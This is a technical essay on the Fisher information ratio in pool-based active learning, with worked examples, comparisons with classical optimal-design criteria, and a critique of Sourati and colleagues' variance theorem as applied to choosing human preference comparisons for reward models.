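# The Fisher information ratio in active learning, and whether its guarantee holds for human preference labels

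## Choosing which comparisons people should label

Active learning is a branch of machine learning where the training algorithm chooses which examples a person, or some other source, will label. Ordinary training uses whatever labelled data the developer already has, whereas an active learner starts with many unlabelled examples and requests labels for the small number that should improve the model most. Statisticians study a closely related problem called optimal experimental design.

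Companies that build language models face this problem when they collect human preferences. They show an annotator a prompt with two responses and record which one the annotator prefers. A model can generate millions of response pairs, but people take a long time to judge them. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) logged about seven minutes (419 seconds) for a single choice between two long responses. Even with that much time, their annotators agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

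The Skywork team had 40 million pairs and fewer than 20 trained annotators for its reward models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team produced about 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for roughly nine months, or about 100,000 human labels in total. These covered a quarter of one per cent of the pairs, and the team used language models and automatic filters for the rest. Specialist subjects need specialist annotators, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters advertising that rate for attorneys.

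One criterion for choosing which pairs people see is the Fisher information ratio, which compares the information in the labels a developer buys with the information that matters for the examples the model will later face. Its main justification is a theorem that Sourati, Akcakaya and colleagues (2016) proved in *Asymptotic Analysis of Objectives based on Fisher Information in Active Learning*. The theorem relates the ratio to the variance of a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how far a fitted model's predictions differ from the true probabilities.

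We then need to ask whether the Fisher information ratio bounds that variance, and whether the bound would justify using the ratio to allocate a labelling budget for human preferences. Even if the mathematics is sound, using it this way could be a mistake, because the theorem assumes that labels follow the fitted model exactly, and people may not answer that way.

### From preference labels to a trained model

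Preference labels usually affect a language model through a reward model, a second model that scores responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard sequence. Developers first train a language model on demonstrations of good answers, then collect comparisons between pairs of its responses. To build the reward model, they take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single score, and adjust it until the responses people preferred tend to score higher. They usually relate scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Reinforcement learning then trains the original language model to produce responses with high scores. A penalty keeps it close to its starting point, because otherwise the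 training can exploit errors in the reward model.

A reward model can also steer a language model without retraining it. In best-of-N, the developer generates several responses to a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and fit the language model to the comparisons themselves, but they need the same kind of labels. With all these methods, a modest number of human choices shapes the model's behaviour on far more prompts that no annotator saw. Liu, Shi and Sun therefore treat the choice of comparisons as a design problem, in which each new comparison should improve the reward model as much as possible for its cost.

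### Pool-based active learning

Active learning is usually pool-based, meaning that the algorithm chooses which examples to have labelled from a fixed set of unlabelled ones, the pool. Each example sent for labelling is called a query, and here it is a prompt with two responses to compare. The algorithm fits a model to a small initial set of labels, ranks the pool by some measure of usefulness, sends the top-ranked queries to annotators, adds their answers to the training data and fits the model again. Any such method has to beat the baseline of drawing queries from the pool at random.

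Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, illustrates the potential gain with a toy example in which a straight line must separate two overlapping clouds of 200 points each on a plane. A logistic regression fitted to 30 randomly chosen labeled points classified 70% of the remaining points correctly. When the algorithm chose which 30 points to label, accuracy rose to 90%. Most of the random points lay deep inside one cloud, where a label does little to fix the position of the line, while the chosen points lay near the boundary. The gain was smaller on real text. In separating newsgroup posts about baseball from posts about hockey, accuracy after 30 labels was 81% with active learning and 73% without.

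Both results come from uncertainty sampling, the simplest rule in use, which queries the example whose predicted probability is nearest to one half. A known weakness of this rule is that it can choose an outlier that lies exactly on the boundary but resembles nothing else in the pool, so its label hardly improves predictions for other examples. Settles presents the Fisher information ratio as one remedy, since it takes the whole pool into account.

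With preference data, a model may predict 0.5 for a comparison because it has no relevant evidence or because people are evenly split. More labels improve the prediction only in the first case, because in the second it is already right. A better rule for choosing comparisons needs to measure how much a label reveals about the quantities the model estimates, and Fisher information is the standard measure.

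### What one label reveals about a probability

A developer asks 20 annotators which of two responses to a single prompt, A or B, they prefer, and 14 choose A. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers A.

The likelihood of a candidate value of θ is the probability of getting exactly these labels if that value were true. It is θ multiplied by itself 14 times, times (1 − θ) multiplied by itself 6 times. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

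log-likelihood = 14 log θ + 6 log(1 − θ)

Maximum likelihood estimation picks the value of θ that makes this quantity largest. To find it, take the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to θ, which statisticians call the score:

score = 14/θ − 6/(1 − θ)

The score is +16 at θ = 0.5, so a larger θ would fit the labels better, and −12.5 at θ = 0.8, so a smaller θ would. It is zero at θ = 0.7, which is the maximum likelihood estimate, θ̂, and equals the share of annotators who chose A. Brown's *The Observed Fisher Information and Fisher Information for the Binomial Model* goes through the same steps for a count of correct answers in a psychology experiment.

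Now suppose that the true parameter, θ0, is 0.6. The developer does not know this, but it lets us work out what a single label is worth. A label for A has a score of 1/0.6, or 1.67, at the true value. A label for B has a score of −1/0.4, or −2.5. Weighted by their probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the two cancel, and the score at the true parameter always averages zero in this way. What matters is its spread. The average of the squared score is the Fisher information, and here it is

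0.6 × 1.67² + 0.4 × 2.5² = 4.17

which equals 1/(0.6 × 0.4). For any yes/no probability the Fisher information of one label is 1/(θ0(1 − θ0)).

Fisher information measures precision. Information from independent labels adds up, so 20 labels carry about 83 units. The reciprocal, 0.012, is exactly the variance of θ̂ across repeated surveys of 20 annotators. The standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.11, so an estimate of 0.7 would not be unusual when the truth is 0.6. Halving the typical error would take four times as many labels.

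How much information a label carries depends on the parameter being estimated. For θ, the probability that an annotator prefers A, a label carries about 21 units of information when 95% of annotators prefer A and only 4 when they split evenly. A survey can estimate a probability near 0.95 more precisely than one near 0.5 because the labels vary less. Reward models, however, use the log-odds, log(θ/(1 − θ)). On that scale the information in one label is the reciprocal, θ0(1 − θ0), which is 0.25 for an even split and about 0.05 when 95% agree. Lopsided comparisons are therefore less informative for reward models, which is why uncertainty sampling selects comparisons that split annotators evenly.

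A real reward model has many parameters, so the score is a list of slopes, one for each. The Fisher information becomes a matrix, the expected outer product of the score with itself. Its diagonal entries give the information about each parameter when the others are known. The off-diagonal entries measure how much the effects of two parameters on the labels overlap. Inverting the matrix and dividing by the number of labels gives the approximate variances and covariances of the estimates, just as taking the reciprocal did for θ.

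### Query distribution and target distribution

When the pool contains only one comparison, the developer can choose only the number of annotators. With many kinds of comparisons in the pool, the developer can also choose which to label. The developer wants the trained model to be accurate on examples from the target distribution, p, and draws the labelled examples from the query distribution, q.

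The pool and the target can differ by accident. Developers seldom know in advance what users will ask, so they use the pool in place of the target. The two can also differ because some pairs are easier to label. The Skywork annotators prioritised pairs with an objective answer and little controversy, and discarded pairs they could not decide. Liu, Zeng and colleagues explain that many pairs were extremely ambiguous, for instance when the user's request was vague and both responses only asked for clarification. Users still send vague requests, so the labelled pairs contained a larger share of clear cases than the target did.

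Active learning deliberately labels a different mix of comparisons from the one users produce. Suppose nine in ten of a developer's users ask everyday questions and one in ten asks for help with code. If the everyday comparisons all bear on the same few parameters, and a few hundred labels are enough to estimate them, dividing the labelling budget in those proportions may waste much of it. The developer might do better to use a third of the queries for code comparisons.

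Under the theorem's assumptions, such a lopsided sample does not bias the estimate. Maximum likelihood uses only the probability of each label given its comparison, and that probability is the same however the comparison was chosen. Sourati and colleagues assume that a single true parameter generates the labels under both the query distribution q and the target distribution p. The choice of q therefore changes how precisely the data determine the parameter, but not the value that the estimate approaches as labels accumulate. The ratio combines two matrices, I_q, which averages the information over the queries, and I_p, which averages it over the target. All this requires that some value of the parameter can reproduce the labelling process. If none can, changing q can also change the value that the estimate approaches.

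### A log-likelihood ratio that is not a test

In most statistics courses a likelihood ratio serves to test hypotheses. The analyst computes how probable a data set is under each of two hypotheses and rejects one of them if the ratio is extreme enough. The log-likelihood ratio in the active-learning theorem has the same algebraic form and a different job. It takes one labelled example and subtracts the log-probability of its label under the true parameter from the log-probability under the estimate:

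log p(label | example, θ̂) − log p(label | example, θ0)

This number measures error, so it would be zero for every example if the estimate were perfect. Nobody uses it to reject anything, and it can't be computed outside a simulation because θ0 is unknown.

In the survey above, the estimated probability of choosing A was 0.7 and the true probability was 0.6. If a new annotator chooses A, the log-likelihood ratio is log(0.7/0.6), or +0.15, so the estimate happened to predict that label slightly better than the true probability did. If the annotator chooses B, the ratio is log(0.3/0.4), or −0.29. Since 60% of new annotators choose A, the average is −0.023. The average on new labels can never be positive, because no prediction is more accurate on average than the true probabilities. With the sign reversed, this average is the excess log-loss, which measures how much predictive accuracy is lost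 by using the estimate instead of the true probabilities.

By contrast, the log-likelihood ratio summed over the 20 labels that produced the estimate is +0.43. This sum could not have been negative, because θ̂ was chosen to fit those labels best. Sourati and colleagues distinguish this case from the ratio on examples from the target distribution, which their theorem concerns. For a single parameter, as the labels accumulate, the distribution of the sum over the training labels approaches that of half a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom, which averages 0.5, while the ratio on any one given example shrinks towards zero.

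The variance in the theorem measures how much the log-likelihood ratio on a fixed new label would vary if the developer collected the training labels many times. Another 20 annotators might have split 11 to 9, for an estimate of 0.55, and the ratio on a new label for A would then have been −0.09 instead of +0.15. The theorem uses this variance in the limit of very many training labels, rescaled so that it does not shrink to zero, and averaged over the target distribution.

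With any finite number of annotators, the log-likelihood ratio has no finite variance, although its limiting distribution does. In a survey of 20 annotators, for example, there is about one chance in 27,000 that all of them choose A. The estimate is then exactly 1, the fitted model gives B a probability of zero, and the log-likelihood ratio on a new label for B is minus infinity. Even that small chance rules out a finite variance. Vos (2026), in *On the Role of Fisher Information, Variance and Asymptotics in Statistical Inference*, makes the general point that a distribution can converge to a normal curve without its variance converging to that curve's variance. Restricting θ to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99 removes the infinity. The assumptions of Sourati and colleagues amount to some restriction of this kind, but they do not make the variance at 20 labels equal to the limiting variance.

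## What the Fisher information ratio measures

The Fisher information ratio (FIR) combines the two information matrices into a single number:

FIR = tr(I_q⁻¹ I_p)

Here tr, the trace, adds up the entries on a matrix's main diagonal. A smaller ratio is better.

The matrix I_p determines how much an error in the parameters increases the log-loss on the target. If the estimate misses the true parameters by a small amount e, the excess log-loss is roughly ½ eᵀ I_p e, or ½ I_p e² with one parameter. In the survey of 20 annotators, the estimated log-odds of choosing A were 0.85 and the true log-odds were 0.41, an error of 0.44. The Fisher information per label on that scale was 0.24, so the formula gives ½ × 0.24 × 0.44², or 0.023, which agrees with the exact calculation to three decimal places. With many parameters, I_p is large in directions (combinations of parameters) that strongly affect predictions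 on the target examples and small in directions that hardly affect them.

The inverse matrix I_q⁻¹, divided by the number of labels n, describes the likely size of the errors. It is large in directions where the queries provide little information. Multiplying it by the target's Fisher information matrix and taking the trace weights the uncertainty in each direction by its importance for the target. With many labels, the average excess log-loss is about FIR/(2n), so halving the ratio halves the number of labels needed for the same excess loss.

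If the developer draws queries at random from the target distribution, q equals p and I_q⁻¹ I_p is the identity matrix. Its diagonal entries are all one, so the FIR equals d, the number of parameters. Random queries therefore need d/FIR times as many labels as another choice of queries to reach the same accuracy, where FIR is the ratio for that other choice. In a model with ten parameters, for example, queries with an FIR of 5 would need half as many labels as random ones, provided that the model is correct and there are enough labels for the approximation to hold.

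### Dividing labels between types of question

Suppose that users ask d types of question and that each type has its own parameter. It might be the log-odds that an annotator prefers the more detailed of two answers, which could differ between everyday questions and questions about code. A label on one type reveals nothing about the others, so both information matrices are diagonal. If type i makes up a share p_i of the target and q_i of the queries, and one label on it carries c_i units of information, the matrices have entries p_i c_i and q_i c_i. The information per label cancels:

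FIR = Σ p_i/q_i

With separate parameters, c_i drops out because two effects cancel exactly. Comparisons that split annotators evenly carry more information about the log-odds than lopsided ones, but an error in the log-odds also changes the predicted probability more when annotators are evenly split. The developer therefore has no reason to favour the types on which annotators disagree.

In the earlier example of everyday and code questions, p = (0.9, 0.1). The table shows how the FIR changes with the share of queries about code.

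| Share of queries about code | Everyday term | Code term | FIR | Labels needed to match 1,000 random ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 2.00 | 2.95 | 1,474 |
| 10% (random sampling) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1,000 |
| 25% | 1.20 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 800 |
| 33% | 1.35 | 0.30 | 1.65 | 825 |
| 50% | 1.80 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 1,000 |

The best split is 75% everyday and 25% code, which needs 20% fewer labels than random sampling. Starting from random sampling, moving a few queries from everyday questions to code lowers the code term at a rate of p_i/q_i² = 0.1/0.1², or 10, and raises the everyday term at a rate of only 0.9/0.9², or 1.1. Moving more queries keeps lowering the FIR until the two rates are equal, which happens when each q_i is proportional to the square root of p_i. The FIR is then (Σ√p_i)², or 1.6 here.

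The best design needs 800 labels to match the average expected excess log-loss that random sampling reaches with 1,000, but it does worse on everyday questions. Random sampling would use 900 labels on everyday questions and 100 on code, whereas the best design uses 600 and 200. Expected excess log-loss therefore rises by half on everyday questions and halves on code questions. A developer who cares more about one group of users than their share of questions suggests would have to give that group more weight in p.

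Savings can be much larger than 20% under the same formula. *Convergence Rates of Active Learning for Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Chaudhuri, Kakade and colleagues, 2015) gives a linear regression example with one common direction and d − 1 rare ones, each with probability 1/d². Random sampling always has an FIR of d, while the best design in this example has an FIR below 4 however large d becomes. With 100 directions, the 99 rare ones together make up just under 1% of the target, but the best design devotes almost half of its labels to them. Each label is then worth about 25 random ones. If all the directions are equally common, random sampling is already the best design.

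The comparison in the example with 100 directions is also meaningful only with a very large sample. Each rare direction appears once in 10,000 random draws, so a random sample of 1,000 labels would miss most of them. If the queries miss a direction, I_q has no inverse and the data cannot determine that parameter.

### When types share parameters

The square-root rule depends on the types having separate parameters. Suppose instead that one parameter, the weight people give to detail, governs both everyday and code comparisons. A label on an everyday comparison might carry 0.05 units of information about it and a label on a code comparison 0.25, because the two answers to a coding question usually differ more in detail. A label on a random comparison from the target then carries an average of 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.07 units. If the developer labels only code comparisons, the FIR is 0.07/0.25,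 or 0.28, and 280 labels give as much information as 1,000 random ones. With a single parameter, the FIR is a ratio of two amounts of information, which is where the name comes from.

So code questions, which make up 10% of all questions, should get a quarter of the labels under one model and all of them under the other. The split depends on the developer's assumption about what the two types of question have in common, which the FIR does not test. If code questions got all the labels, the developer could not discover from the new data that people weigh detail differently on everyday questions.

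Most models lie between these extremes, with parameters that partly overlap. In logistic regression, an example with features x and predicted probability π contributes π(1 − π) x xᵀ to the information matrix. The factor π(1 − π) is largest when π is one half, and x xᵀ gives the direction in which the label is informative. Hoi, Jin and Lyu (2006), in *Large-Scale Text Categorization by Batch Mode Active Learning*, use this formula to explain how the FIR differs from uncertainty sampling. When choosing a single document from a set whose feature vectors all have the same length, minimising the FIR tends to select an uncertain one. The methods can differ when choosing two documents. If the two most uncertain documents are nearly identical and a third, slightly less uncertain, is quite different, uncertainty sampling selects the near-duplicates. Adding the second near-duplicate leaves the average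 information matrix almost unchanged, while the third document adds information in a new direction and can reduce the FIR more.

### Comparison with the classical design criteria

Statisticians call a choice of queries a design, and they have long had to compress its information matrix into one number before they could compare designs. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the field, lists the standard choices:

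- An A-optimal design minimises tr(I_q⁻¹), and so the average variance of the parameter estimates.
- A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of I_q, which minimises the volume of the confidence region for all the parameters together.
- A G-optimal design minimises the largest variance of any prediction.

L-optimality minimises tr(I_q⁻¹ L) for a matrix L that the statistician chooses, and setting L to I_p gives the FIR. In linear regression with constant noise variance, the FIR is proportional to the average variance of the predictions over the target. Statisticians call minimising this average I-optimality, and *Revisiting the effect of greediness on the efficacy of exchange algorithms* (2023) gives this criterion in the same trace form for a target spread evenly over the design space.

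Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that the experimental-design literature does not settle which of these numbers to use. They aim to minimise expected log-loss on the unlabelled pool, which leads to the FIR, tr(I_q⁻¹ I_p). The argument for the FIR over its rivals therefore depends on the argument for using log-loss as the goal.

In the two-type example, the A-, D- and G-optimal designs all split the labels equally between the types if a label carries the same information in both. None of these criteria depends on how often users ask each type of question. The equal split has an FIR of 2, so it is no better than random sampling for this target.

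Another weakness of A-optimality is that the design depends on the units of the parameters. If the developer records the code parameter in units a tenth as large, its variance becomes 100 times as large, and the A-optimal design gives code 91% of the labels instead of 50%. D-optimal designs do not change with the units. Neither do designs that minimise the FIR, because the effects of the change on I_p and I_q cancel.

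Sourati and colleagues connect the FIR to D-optimality through a lower bound. The eigenvalues of I_q⁻¹ I_p, which in the two-type example are just the terms p_i/q_i, add up to the FIR and multiply to the determinant. Since an arithmetic mean is never smaller than the geometric mean,

tr(I_q⁻¹ I_p) ≥ d · det(I_q⁻¹ I_p)^(1/d)

The 2016 text omits the power 1/d from the right-hand side of the inequality, and without it the inequality can fail. When 5% of the queries are about code, the FIR is 2.95, which is above the correct lower bound of 2.75 but below the printed bound of 3.79.

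A D-optimal design minimises this lower bound, because I_p does not depend on the queries. But lowering the bound can raise the FIR itself. For example, moving from the 75/25 split to an equal split lowers the bound from 1.39 to 1.20 but raises the FIR from 1.6 to 2.

### When the target is uncertain

D-optimality has an advantage when the developer is unsure what users will ask. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that, for linear models, D-optimal designs are the same as G-optimal designs, which minimize the largest prediction variance. *Combinatorial Pure Exploration with Full-Bandit or Partial Linear Feedback* (2020) states the result compactly. In suitable units, the prediction variance averages exactly d over the design's own examples, for the same reason that the FIR equals d when q = p. The largest variance therefore cannot be less than d, and a D-optimal design attains d.

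The FIR is an average of these variances over the target. Under a D-optimal design, it therefore cannot exceed d for any target made up of examples in the pool, and no other design has a better worst-case guarantee. The argument extends to logistic regression if the developer knows the true parameter.

In the two-type example, an equal split has an FIR of 2 whatever the users ask. The 75/25 split has an FIR of 1.6 if code makes up a tenth of the questions, but 2.67 if it turns out to make up half. Its FIR is higher than the equal split's whenever code makes up more than 25% of the questions. A developer with good records of what users ask should therefore minimise the FIR, while one launching a new product may be better off with a D-optimal design.

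### Why the trace of the information is a poor substitute

Inverting a large matrix takes a lot of computation, so some early methods maximised tr(I_q) instead. Chaudhuri and colleagues call this A-optimality in their account of earlier work, but *Optimal experimental design* warns that maximising the trace of the information matrix is not equivalent to minimising the trace of its inverse.

In the two-type example, if every label carries the same information, tr(I_q) is the same for every split, including one with no code questions, for which the FIR is infinite. If code labels carry slightly more information, the trace is largest when the developer labels only code questions. This happens because the trace adds up the information in each label separately, so the hundredth label on a question type counts as much as the first. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning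 and Active Sampling via Fisher Information*, identify the same fault in newer methods that rely on this trace. These methods can fill a batch with redundant examples.

### From regression to text classification

The criterion began in regression, where the labels are numbers. According to *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015), optimal design goes back to Smith in 1918, and Kiefer first set it out in its modern form in 1959. In linear regression the information matrix does not depend on the unknown parameters, so a statistician can work out the best design before collecting any data. In logistic regression it generally does, so the developer needs at least a rough estimate of the parameters before choosing a design. The example with separate types is an exception only because the information per label cancels.

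Settles traces the machine-learning version to Cohn and colleagues, who in 1996 applied Fedorov's 1972 theory of experimental design to neural networks and other regression models. They split a model's expected error into noise in the labels, bias from the form of the model, and variance from the limited training data. Choosing queries can reduce only the variance, so they looked for the query that would reduce it most. Their approximation of the variance for neural networks multiplies a prediction's sensitivity to the model's parameters by the uncertainty in those parameters, much as the FIR does. But the method applied only to numerical outputs, and the algorithm generated its own queries, which is awkward when the queries are texts a person has to read.

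Zhang and Oles (2000), in *A probability analysis on the value of unlabeled data for classification problems*, brought the idea to classification. They argued that active learning suits models whose parameters affect the probability of a label given the example, but not which examples occur. The Bradley–Terry reward model is one such model. According to Sourati and colleagues, Zhang and Oles also stated that the expected log-likelihood ratio shrinks in proportion to 1/n, with tr(I_q⁻¹ I_p) as the constant. The approximation at the start of this section has an extra factor of −½, which does not affect which design is best.

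Zhang and Oles did not publish a proof of the link to log-likelihood, which Chen and Biros (2023) describe in *FIRAL* as "claimed without proof". Others nevertheless took up the criterion. Hoi and colleagues used it in 2006 to choose whole batches of documents for labelling, to avoid retraining the classifier after every label. In 2008 Settles and Craven extended it to models that label sequences, such as the words in a sentence, and Sourati and colleagues cite them for the name "Fisher information ratio". Chaudhuri and colleagues proved bounds on the average log-loss in 2015, and Sourati and colleagues published their theorem about the variance a year later.

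## The variance theorem, and why its bound is an equality

Sourati and colleagues justify the FIR by how much the log-likelihood ratio varies from one training set to another. Their Theorem 4 is

E_p[ Var_q( lim √n · [ℓ(θ̂) − ℓ(θ0)] ) ] ≤ tr(I_q⁻¹ I_p)

Here ℓ(θ) is the log-probability of a given label on a given example, so the square brackets contain the log-likelihood ratio, and the factor √n keeps it from shrinking to zero. Var_q is the variance across training sets drawn from q, and E_p is the average over labelled examples from the target. The right-hand side is the FIR at the true parameter.

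### The assumptions

Sourati and colleagues number their assumptions A0 to A8. In plain words:

- **A0.** The parameter affects the probability of each label given the example, but not which examples occur.
- **A1.** Different parameter values give different label probabilities on at least some examples.
- **A2.** A label that is possible under one parameter value is possible under all of them.
- **A3.** The labels come from the model itself, at the true parameter θ0.
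- **A4.** The training examples are independent draws from q.
- **A5.** The target examples come from p, and their labels follow the same model with the same θ0.
- **A6.** The log-probability of a label has three continuous derivatives with respect to the parameter.
- **A7.** The allowed parameter values form a closed and bounded set, and θ0 lies inside it, away from the edge.
- **A8.** The Fisher information matrix is invertible at every allowed parameter value, for the queries as well as for the target.

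Logistic regression satisfies A0, A2 and A6 automatically. A8 fails if the queries leave out a whole type of question that has its own parameter. A4 fails, strictly speaking, as soon as the developer uses early labels to choose later queries. A3 is the hardest assumption to believe when the labels come from people.

The proof also needs an assumption that is not on the list. The standard theorem about maximum likelihood guarantees that some sequence of points where the score is zero converges to θ0, but a likelihood with several peaks has several such points. Sourati and colleagues assume that there is only one, at least in the limit, or that some outside procedure picks the right one. This assumption holds in logistic regression because the log-likelihood has a single peak, but it is not guaranteed when a developer trains every layer of a neural reward model.

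### The proof

The first step is to find how far the estimate typically lies from the truth. At θ̂ the scores of the n training labels add up to zero. Close to θ0 the total score is nearly a straight-line function of the parameter, with a slope of about −n I_q, so

θ̂ − θ0 ≈ I_q⁻¹ S/n

where S is the total score at θ0. S is a sum of n independent terms, each with mean zero and covariance I_q. By the central limit theorem, S/√n therefore approaches a normal distribution with covariance I_q. Multiplying by I_q⁻¹ turns that covariance into I_q⁻¹ I_q I_q⁻¹, which is just I_q⁻¹, and so

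√n (θ̂ − θ0) → N(0, I_q⁻¹)

The cancellation depends on A3. The outer matrices come from the curvature of the log-likelihood, and the middle one comes from the spread of the scores. The curvature and the spread are equal only because the labels follow the model.

Next, fix one labelled example and let g be its score at θ0. When the error in the estimate is small, the log-likelihood ratio on this example is approximately gᵀ(θ̂ − θ0). The training labels make θ̂ random, but g is a fixed list of numbers, so the ratio is a fixed weighted sum of nearly normal errors. Statisticians call this argument the delta method. It shows that √n times the ratio has a limiting variance of

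gᵀ I_q⁻¹ g

The last step averages this over the target distribution. A single number is its own trace, and the order of multiplication inside a trace can be rotated, so gᵀ I_q⁻¹ g equals tr(I_q⁻¹ g gᵀ). Only g varies from one target example to the next, and the average of g gᵀ over the target is I_p by definition:

E_p[gᵀ I_q⁻¹ g] = tr(I_q⁻¹ E_p[g gᵀ]) = tr(I_q⁻¹ I_p)

The expected variance on the left of the theorem equals the FIR, because no step in this derivation introduces an inequality.

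### Where the inequality comes from

Sourati and colleagues reach an inequality because they treat labelled examples whose score g is zero as a separate case. For these examples, the first-order term vanishes and the log-likelihood ratio shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. Multiplied by √n, it still goes to zero, so its limiting variance is zero. That is correct, but the general formula gᵀ I_q⁻¹ g also gives zero when g is zero, so it already covers this case.

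Their proof instead introduces R0, the set of all labelled examples with zero score, and P(R0), the probability that an example from the target falls in that set. It then writes the variance at a given labelled example as

[1 − P(R0)] · gᵀ I_q⁻¹ g + P(R0) · 0

and obtains the inequality by dropping the factor 1 − P(R0), which is at most one. But a given labelled example either has a zero score or does not. How often such examples turn up matters only when averaging over the target, which the proof does in its next line. The zero-score examples therefore reduce the total twice.

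The error shows up in a comparison that allows ties. Suppose annotators can answer A, B or "tie", with probabilities proportional to e^(θ/2), e^(−θ/2) and 1, and that the true θ is zero, so each answer has probability ⅓. The scores, which are the derivatives of the log-probabilities with respect to θ, are +½ for A and −½ for B. The score for a tie is 0 because the probability of a tie peaks at θ = 0. The Fisher information is therefore ⅓ × ¼ + ⅓ × ¼ = 1/6. If the queries and the target both consist of this comparison alone, the FIR is 1. The limiting variances are ¼ × 6 = 1.5 for A, 1.5 for B and 0 for a tie. These average 1, which equals the FIR. The expression in the published proof has an extra factor of 1 − ⅓, so it averages ⅔.

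The theorem is still true, since a quantity that equals the FIR is also no greater than it, but the intermediate expression is wrong. The theorem also states that equality holds when zero-score examples have probability zero, but that condition is unnecessary. The proof appears in the text dated October 2016. In the 2017 abstract in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, Sourati and colleagues still describe the FIR as an asymptotic upper bound on the expected variance.

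The tie example also shows that the paper's Theorem 3, which gives the limiting distribution of the ratio at a single labelled example, is missing a factor of ½. For a tie, the log-probability has a second derivative of −1/6, so the ratio is about −(1/12)(θ̂ − θ0)². Since n(θ̂ − θ0)² behaves like 6 times a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom, n times the ratio behaves like −½ times that variable, whereas the printed formula gives −1 times it. The paper's variance for this case, which comes to ½ here, is correct and agrees only with the corrected formula.

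For logistic models the separate case hardly matters. With features x, predicted probability π and a label y coded as 0 or 1, the score is (y − π)x. Since π is never exactly 0 or 1, the score vanishes only when every feature is zero. In a Bradley–Terry reward model that is linear in its features, x is the difference between the two responses' features, so the score vanishes only when those features are identical. The predicted probability is then one half for every parameter value, and the ratio is zero.

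### Why the difference matters

A design that minimises an upper bound may not minimise the quantity it bounds. Sourati and colleagues use a second inequality, tr(I_q⁻¹ I_p) ≤ tr(I_q⁻¹) · tr(I_p), to get a criterion that does not require knowing the target. In the earlier example of everyday and code questions, with equally informative labels on both, raising the share of code queries from a quarter to half lowers this bound from 5.33 to 4 but raises the FIR from 1.6 to 2. A developer who minimised the bound would therefore choose the worse of these two designs.

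The FIR equals the expected limiting variance, so a developer who minimises the FIR is already minimising that variance. Sourati and colleagues regard the variance as the more reasonable objective but consider it intractable, so they present the FIR as an approximation to it.

Later work repeated the weaker reading. Chen and Biros describe the 2017 result as an upper bound, and so do Xu and Kazantsev in *Understanding Goal-Oriented Active Learning via Influence Functions* (2019). The result partly inspired Xu and Kazantsev to try a different objective. They scored each candidate query by how much its label would reduce the trace of the Fisher information on unlabelled data, computed from the fitted model. They found that this was a poor goal and that achieving it conflicted with learning from few labels.

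The derivation above helps explain their result. The matrix I_p in the theorem depends on the target distribution and the true parameter, so the choice of queries can't change it. Queries can change only I_q, which the new objective leaves out. In logistic regression, the trace on unlabelled data is the average of π(1 − π) times the squared length of x. A fitted model can reduce this trace by making more confident predictions, whether or not they are right.

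### Which labels the variance comes from

The average in the theorem conceals large differences between labels. Take a single comparison on which 90% of annotators prefer A. In terms of the probability itself, the score is 1/0.9, or 1.11, for a label of A and −1/0.1, or −10, for a label of B. The Fisher information is 1/(0.9 × 0.1), or 11.1, and its inverse is 0.09. The limiting variances are therefore

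- for A, 1.11² × 0.09 = 1/9
- for B, 10² × 0.09 = 9

The values 1/9 and 9, weighted by the probabilities of their labels, contribute 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1 and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, so the unlikely label accounts for 90% of the total. The total is 1, which matches the FIR for one parameter when the queries and the target are the same.

Using the log-odds as the parameter changes the scores to 0.1 and −0.9 and the information to 0.09, but the two variances stay the same because the log-likelihood ratio compares predicted probabilities, which do not depend on the choice of parameter. In general, a label with probability π has a limiting variance of (1 − π)/π in this one-comparison model, so it contributes 1 − π to the average.

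With 1,000 training labels, the estimated probability of A has a standard deviation of about 0.0095. The absolute error is the same for both predictions, but it is about 1% of 0.9 and 9.5% of 0.1, and the error in a log probability depends on the relative error. Most of the uncertainty that the theorem averages is therefore about the probability of the less popular answer.

### From the variance to the excess log-loss

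The earlier approximation for the excess log-loss follows from the same ingredients. With e again standing for the error θ̂ − θ0, the log-likelihood ratio on a labelled example is, to second order,

gᵀe + ½ eᵀHe

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the log-probability at θ0. Now average over the target. The first term disappears, because the score at the true parameter averages zero. The average of H is −I_p, which is another way of defining the Fisher information. So the average ratio is about −½ eᵀ I_p e, and the excess log-loss, which is its negative, is about ½ eᵀ I_p e.

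This is the excess for one training set. Across training sets, the average of e eᵀ is about I_q⁻¹/n, and therefore

expected excess log-loss ≈ tr(I_q⁻¹ I_p)/(2n) = FIR/(2n)

The average variance of the unscaled log-likelihood ratio is about FIR/n, twice the excess log-loss. Both come from the same quadratic form, because for a given error e the average of (gᵀe)² over the target is eᵀ I_p e. If the estimate in the example is 0.91 instead of 0.9, the log-likelihood ratio is +0.011 on a label of A and −0.105 on a label of B. The average squared ratio is then 0.00122, and the excess log-loss is 0.00059, close to half of that.

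To leading order, then, the same queries minimise both quantities. The excess log-loss is still the better reason to minimise the FIR, because variance measures only how much a prediction would change with different training labels, not whether the prediction is right. A reward model that ignored its labels and predicted 0.5 for every comparison would have zero variance. Maximum likelihood avoids this problem in large samples because its bias shrinks faster than its random error, but that is a property of the estimator that a small variance does not establish.

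The excess log-loss needs no such supplement, since it is zero only when the fitted probabilities equal the true ones. It also lets gains on some labels offset losses on others. If the true probability is 0.9, an estimate of 0.91 does slightly better than the truth on nine labels in ten and much worse on the tenth, and the net loss is small. The variance counts both the gains and the losses as instability.

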